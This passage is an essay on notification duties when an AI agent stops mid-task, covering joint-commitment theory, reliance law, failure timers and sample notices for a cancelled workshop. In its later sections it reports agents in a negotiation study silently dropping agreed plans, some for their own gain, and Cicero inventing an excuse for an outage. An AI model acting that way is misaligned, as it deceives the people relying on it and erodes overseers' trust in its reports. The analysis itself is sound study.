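Computer scientists arrived at a similar duty by asking what holds a team together. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) imagine two drivers, the first leading the way because the second doesn't know how to get home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does. If the first driver realises that he doesn't know the way either, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in their arrangement stops him from speeding off without a word. Even if neither gives up, the second driver may see an unexpected turn and wrongly conclude that the first has given up.

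Their solution builds up a definition of joint commitment:

1. One person is committed to a goal if they believe that it hasn't been achieved, want it to be, and go on wanting it until they believe that it has been achieved, that it never will be, or that their reason for wanting it has gone.
2. For two people, the obvious next step is to replace "believe" with "mutually believe", meaning that each believes it, believes that the other does, and so on. This fails when one of them privately learns that the goal is impossible. That person must drop the goal, although the two don't yet mutually believe anything about its failure.
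3. The definition therefore uses a "weak goal". A member has one if they are still pursuing the goal, or if they think it is achieved or impossible and want both members to mutually believe so.
4. Two people are jointly committed if they mutually believe that the goal hasn't been achieved and that both want it. Until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing, they must also mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal.

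A member who privately discovers that the goal is impossible therefore stops working on it and becomes committed to making its status known. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) present this as a bargain in which members accept some overhead in return for protection against certain failures and misunderstandings. Their version also covers a member who learns that the goal has become irrelevant, as when the principal cancels the workshop.

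Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, complained that these definitions are too far from a working system. The gap is especially large for a stopped agent, because Levesque and colleagues assume that members can always communicate. A crashed agent can't send a message and no longer has any goals, so someone else has to take over its duty to tell the others.

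Mutual belief is also an unrealistic standard for email. A principal who sends a warning doesn't know whether it arrived. If the speaker replies, the speaker doesn't know whether the reply arrived, and the same is true for whoever sends any later message. Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and conventions*, cites a proof that mutual belief is unattainable when communication isn't guaranteed. Scanlon's standard of reasonable steps is easier to meet.

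### Rules for whom to tell

Jennings separates a commitment from its convention, the rule that determines when to reconsider the commitment and what to do then. One sample convention, for agents that can't send unlimited messages, works like this:

| What happened | Whom to inform |
|---|---|
| The agent did what it committed to | Everyone with a related commitment |
| The agent dropped the commitment as unattainable or pointless | Everyone who strongly depends on it |
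| The same, with communication capacity to spare | Also those who weakly depend on it |

A dependency is strong if the other party needs the result and can't get it elsewhere, and weak if the result is optional or has other sources. Agents shouldn't broadcast every change, because this overloads the channel and distracts people who aren't affected.

For warnings, it is better to rank people by how much loss a warning would prevent than by how strongly they depend on the agent. The speaker's dependency is weak because they can buy a ticket elsewhere, so a busy agent ranking by dependency could skip the warning. But the warning saves the speaker $150 because they have that alternative.

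Neither theory fully covers a counterparty who isn't a teammate. In *On Acting Together*, a joint commitment requires a shared goal and doesn't exist if one side is suspicious of the other's goals, so the theory doesn't cover a caterer who is still haggling. A caterer who has accepted is a closer fit, because Levesque and colleagues see their theory as a basis for formalising the agreements behind contracts.

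Jennings's account covers more cases, because one agent can depend on another without sharing its goal. But the dependent party has to ask the other to adopt a convention that includes notification, and the other can refuse. A convention can also have an empty list of actions. The account therefore describes how agents might arrange to warn each other, but doesn't show that they must. The duty to notify the guests and the haggling caterer has to come from the expectations that the agent created.

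One practical idea that carries over from Jennings is that both sides should know which convention governs their dealings. An agent's first email to a counterparty could therefore say what will happen if the agent stops, and which address they would then hear from.

### What the law adds

American law has no general rule that someone who stops must tell the people counting on them. It usually makes silence more expensive instead.

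Promissory estoppel is the doctrine closest to the argument for notice. Under section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a promise can bind even if the promiser got nothing in return. The promiser must have had reason to expect the recipient or a third person to act or hold back because of the promise, the promise must have had that effect, and enforcing it must be the only way to avoid injustice. A court may limit the remedy. According to Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, the rule grew out of cases in which people had relied on promises they hadn't bargained for, some of them gifts to churches and schools. Metzger and Phillips, in *Promissory Estoppel and Third Parties*, call its spread perhaps the most significant development in twentieth-century contract law. The disputes over the paving bid in *Drennan* and the supermarket talks in *Red Owl* were both promissory estoppel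 cases.

Section 90 doesn't mention notice, but a warning affects what the person relying on the promise can claim. Suppose the speaker turned down an $800 job on Monday because of the agent's promise, and will pay a non-refundable $300 hotel bill on Wednesday. A warning on Tuesday comes too late to save the job, but a speaker who reads it and still pays for the hotel would have a hard time holding the principal responsible for the $300.

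Australian law addresses notice more directly. *Reasonable Reliance In Estoppel By Conduct*, an article in an Australian law journal, explains that under equitable estoppel, a party can depart from an assumption it led someone to make if it prevents the resulting harm. It can pay compensation or give reasonable notice so that the other person can return to their original position. In *Defeating Reasonable Reliance*, Pratt describes a theory, popular with Anglo-Australian courts and commentators, that estoppel exists to compensate people harmed by reliance, not to enforce promises. On that theory, there is little to compensate if a warning comes before any harm.

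Notice can save money even when a contract clearly binds the principal. In *Rockingham County v. Luten Bridge Co.* (1929), a North Carolina county hired a company to build a bridge, then told it to stop after it had spent about $1,900. The company finished the bridge anyway, and the court refused to make the county pay for the work done after the notice. So if the principal cancels the workshop after the caterer has accepted, a prompt phone call can keep the bill from growing.

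Tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts, imposes a narrow duty on people who begin to help and then stop. Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies to someone who undertakes services that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's property. If they perform carelessly, they are liable for physical harm that results because they increased the risk or the other person relied on them. Section 324A extends this to third parties, such as the patients of a clinic that hired the service. A volunteer may normally stop helping, but must take care not to leave the other person worse off.

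*Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955) involved a problem similar to that of a stopped agent. A tug's barge ran aground, allegedly because the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse had failed. The Supreme Court said the Coast Guard didn't have to provide the light. But once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to discover any failure and either repair the light or warn that it was out.

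An agent that reminds a patient to take insulin might fall under these rules, but the workshop agent almost certainly doesn't, since nobody needs a travel confirmation for physical protection. Negligence law is more restrictive about purely financial loss. CLIC's *Pure economic loss*, part of a public legal information site, explains that in Hong Kong the duty depends on whether the defendant appeared to accept responsibility, and that a clear disclaimer may prevent the duty from arising.

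A footer reading "This assistant may stop at any time" might therefore reduce a principal's legal exposure. Scanlon's account also allows people to qualify what they say. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, gives the wording "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind" and notes how little effort it takes. But if an email says "don't buy a ticket, I'll handle it", a general footer probably won't change what the recipient expects. To work, the qualification has to be in the sentence that makes the promise.

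### Objections to sending notices

If a principal has to keep the reason for the stop confidential, for example because of a security investigation, the notice can leave it out, since the speaker only needs to know that the confirmation may not come. Confidentiality is harder to keep when the stop itself reveals something. If the workshop was a cover for merger talks, an observant guest might infer from the cancellation that the talks had failed. The principal can then protect the guests in another way, such as holding a smaller workshop or covering their losses.

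Notices can also weaken the principal's bargaining position, because a caterer who learns that nobody is handling the negotiation may wait and ask for more. But the caterer needs to be warned only about what the agent led them to expect, and withdrawing an offer requires no explanation. If the principal's advantage depends on the caterer mistakenly continuing to spend money, losing it is a poor reason to stay silent. The objection is strongest when the caterer has spent nothing and expects nothing, but premise 2 doesn't hold in that case anyway.

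When a provider pauses a model, a company with 10,000 open conversations could send 10,000 emails about an outage that lasts ten minutes, and people would soon learn to ignore such emails. The principal should wait long enough to rule out a brief outage, then send one message covering everything to each person whom a warning could save from a real loss. Everyone else can check a status page.

A notice can also be wrong. The agent may recover just after the notice goes out, or an attacker may send a fake one to persuade the caterer to use a new bank account. Writing "we can't yet confirm your travel" instead of "your travel has been cancelled" reduces the first risk, because the travel may never have been cancelled and the agent may still restart. To help recipients spot fakes, a real notice should never ask for money or passwords, and it should let them check it through a phone number or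 address they already had.

### Notices the agent writes itself

The remaining objection is that the agent may be the wrong one to write the warning. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) provides some evidence on how often models warn anyone when nothing requires them to. In the study, pairs of agents shared a limited supply of resources such as wood and stone, and each agent had private projects that needed particular combinations of them. Each agent could send up to five messages before both chose their purchases at the same time. If they asked for more of any resource than existed, both got nothing.

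The study covered 720 four-round games played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. In 492 of the 2,880 rounds (17.1%), an agent stated a concrete plan, bought something materially different and never told its partner about the change. The partner hadn't yet bought anything, so the agent could have warned it.

These abandoned commitments appeared in 41.7% of the rounds where the agents asked for too much, compared with 7.4% of the rounds with the best possible result. This suggests missing warnings hurt results, but doesn't prove they caused the failures. In some cases an agent seemed to forget its own proposal and worked out its purchases from scratch. In others it proposed a split, got its partner's agreement and then switched to a purchase that earned it more.

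In one pairing, when Yao and colleagues showed both agents each other's projects, the share of rounds with conflicting ideas about the situation fell from 37.5% to 1%, but the share with abandoned commitments fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. An agent can understand its partner's needs and still not tell its partner that it has changed its plan.

The counts have limits. A language model labelled the rounds, and in a sample of only 40 it agreed moderately well with human annotators on this label (a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). The definition also includes statements weaker than promises, such as "I'm likely staying away from gold". The study didn't test flagship models, and no agent in it stopped working. Agents told to act for a company might take more care. But without a written policy, the models Wei and colleagues tested told a creditor about a delegate's cancellation in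 at most 19% of runs.

An agent may also invent a reason for its absence. In 2022 Meta tested Cicero, an AI system for the negotiation game Diplomacy, against people online. *AI Deception*, a survey by Park and colleagues (2023), reports that Cicero's infrastructure once went down for ten minutes. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

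Nobody was hurt, and Cicero's excuse probably reflects how online players explain their absences. Current models are far more capable, so Cicero is weak evidence about them. But it shows a risk of letting a restarted agent explain its own outage. The model wasn't running during the outage and may have no record of it, but it can still write a plausible explanation. The harness should supply the facts or send a prepared text. Only a trusted model, working from the harness's records, should write anything longer.

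### Whom to tell, how soon and what to say

The premises also determine who gets a notice. A person needs one if they know about a pending item, could lose something by continuing to rely on it, and can still do something to avoid the loss. The three workshop guests whose invitations never left the queue don't need a notice, because they don't know about the invitations.

Deciding when to send a notice is harder after a crash, because nobody knows how long the outage will last. Suppose that each hour of silence costs the speaker $10 and that an unnecessary notice does $15 of harm. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide when to stop renting skis and buy them without knowing how many days they will ski. The rule is to wait until the total cost of waiting equals the cost of acting, which here takes an hour and a half.

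If the agent recovers within that time, the total cost is the same as if the principal had known the outage would be short. If it doesn't, the total is $30, with $15 for the silence and $15 for the notice. A principal who knew the outage would be long would have sent the notice at once and lost only $15. The rule therefore never costs more than twice the lowest possible amount, and the principal doesn't need to estimate when the agent will recover.

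Losses often come all at once, though. If the cheap fare ends at noon on Tuesday, a notice at 13:00 is nearly useless. The harness should work out when the person will next lose something they can't get back, and send the notice early enough for them to read it before then. Once the principal has decided to cancel, there is nothing to wait for, so the harness should send the notice immediately.

A useful notice contains:

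- who is writing, and for whom
- which event, order or promise it concerns, with the date
- what will not happen, or what is now uncertain
- what the person can safely do now
- someone who is available to reply, and when the next update will come

The notice should leave out other people's names, unconfirmed causes, and guesses such as "we'll be back shortly". It also shouldn't invite replies to a mailbox that nobody reads.

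Some wordings have legal effects that the sender may not intend. Telling the venue "we probably won't need the room" could end the hold. If the caterer has accepted the offer, a definite statement that the principal won't go ahead can count as breaking the contract in advance, and the caterer can then treat the contract as over. After a crash, the notice should say only that the agent has stopped and that a person will confirm the details, because the principal may still want the lunch.

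### Sending a notice without the agent

The fallback script that OpenAI proposed in 2023 still needs something to start it. Several methods can send a notice without the agent, but each can go wrong.

| Method | How it can misfire | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Message prepared in advance | It describes a plan that has since changed, or goes to the wrong people | Fill in names and facts from the outbox and commitment ledger when sending |
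| Separate sending program | It loses access along with the agent, or an attacker takes it over | Give it its own account, fixed texts and permission to write only to people the agent has dealt with |
| Timer that fires when the agent goes silent | It mistakes a network fault for a crash, or crashes together with the agent | Run it on another provider's servers, and have it alert a person first |
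| Fallback date written into the original message | The confirmation arrives just after the date, or the recipient forgets it | Send confirmations a day early and ask for a reply |

The agent's harness sends the timer a regular signal. If the signal comes every five minutes and the timer fires after three are missing, it detects a crash within 10 to 15 minutes. If the network loses 1% of signals at random, the chance of losing any given three in a row is one in a million, so one agent would cause a false alarm about once in nine years. A company with 1,000 agents would have one every three or four days. Real losses also come in clusters, and a 15-minute network failure sets off every timer at once.

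The timer can also miss stops. If a separate part of the harness sends the signal, it may keep sending it while the agent is stuck, so the signal should depend on the agent making progress. A compromised agent also keeps working and signalling, so the principal needs a way to start the notices by hand. An attacker who can block the signal could trigger the notices at a harmful moment, which is another reason to alert a person before sending them.

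For the workshop, the timer could alert the principal and a backup at 10:15 on Tuesday. If neither responds, the separate program would write to each person only when that person's deadline approaches. Just before sending each message, it should check whether the agent has recovered. It also needs idempotency keys, or a restart could send the speaker two warnings.

A fallback date, like an offer's expiry date, takes effect without anyone sending another message. The agent could have written to the speaker on Monday, "If you haven't heard from us by noon on Wednesday, please book your own ticket and we'll refund up to $350." This works only if the principal has approved the refund in advance and the speaker trusts that it will come. Levesque and colleagues suggest something similar in a footnote. If both sides agree on an expiry date, they can treat a joint commitment as over once it passes,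 without settling whether the goal is still achievable.

### Notices for the workshop

Suppose the principal stopped the agent because the workshop planned for November 12 was cancelled. A person should phone the caterer first, because the $4,200 offer is still open. The other notices can go by email.

To the caterer, after the call:

> We withdraw our offer of $4,200 for catering the workshop on November 12. Please don't buy food or book staff for it. If you have already accepted, please call me today so we can settle what you have spent.

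To the two invited guests, separately:

> We have cancelled the November 12 workshop, so please feel free to make other plans. If you get another invitation, please ignore it. You can reach me at this address.

To the speaker:

> We have cancelled the November 12 workshop and won't be arranging your travel. If you have spent money or turned down work because of it, please let me know, as I'd like to put that right.

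To the venue:

> You are holding a room for us until Friday at 17:00. We no longer need it, so you can let it to someone else.

The notice to the speaker offers to discuss losses because the agent's promise affected the speaker's plans. The notice to the venue gives up the hold, so only someone who is sure the workshop is off should send it. The principal doesn't write to the three guests in the queue or to the public, as long as someone has unscheduled Wednesday's announcement.

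After a crash with the workshop still on, the two invited guests need no notice, because nothing has changed for them. If nobody has responded to the alerts and the speaker's fare is about to rise, the separate program can send:

> The assistant arranging your travel for the November 12 workshop has stopped working, and we can't yet confirm your booking. Please call the workshop office on the number in your speaker agreement before you buy a ticket.

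The wording is "can't yet confirm" because another company's travel agent may already have bought the ticket, which is also why the speaker is asked to call first. If nobody is there to answer the phone, the fallback date is the better protection.

After a suspected compromise, the principal should write to everyone the agent has dealt with, from a different account:

> Please disregard any message you received from our workshop assistant after 09:00 on Tuesday, especially one with new payment details. To check whether a message is genuine, call us on the number you used before Tuesday.

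This notice should give the earliest time the attacker could have taken control, even if some genuine messages came after it. The principal can reconfirm those messages individually.
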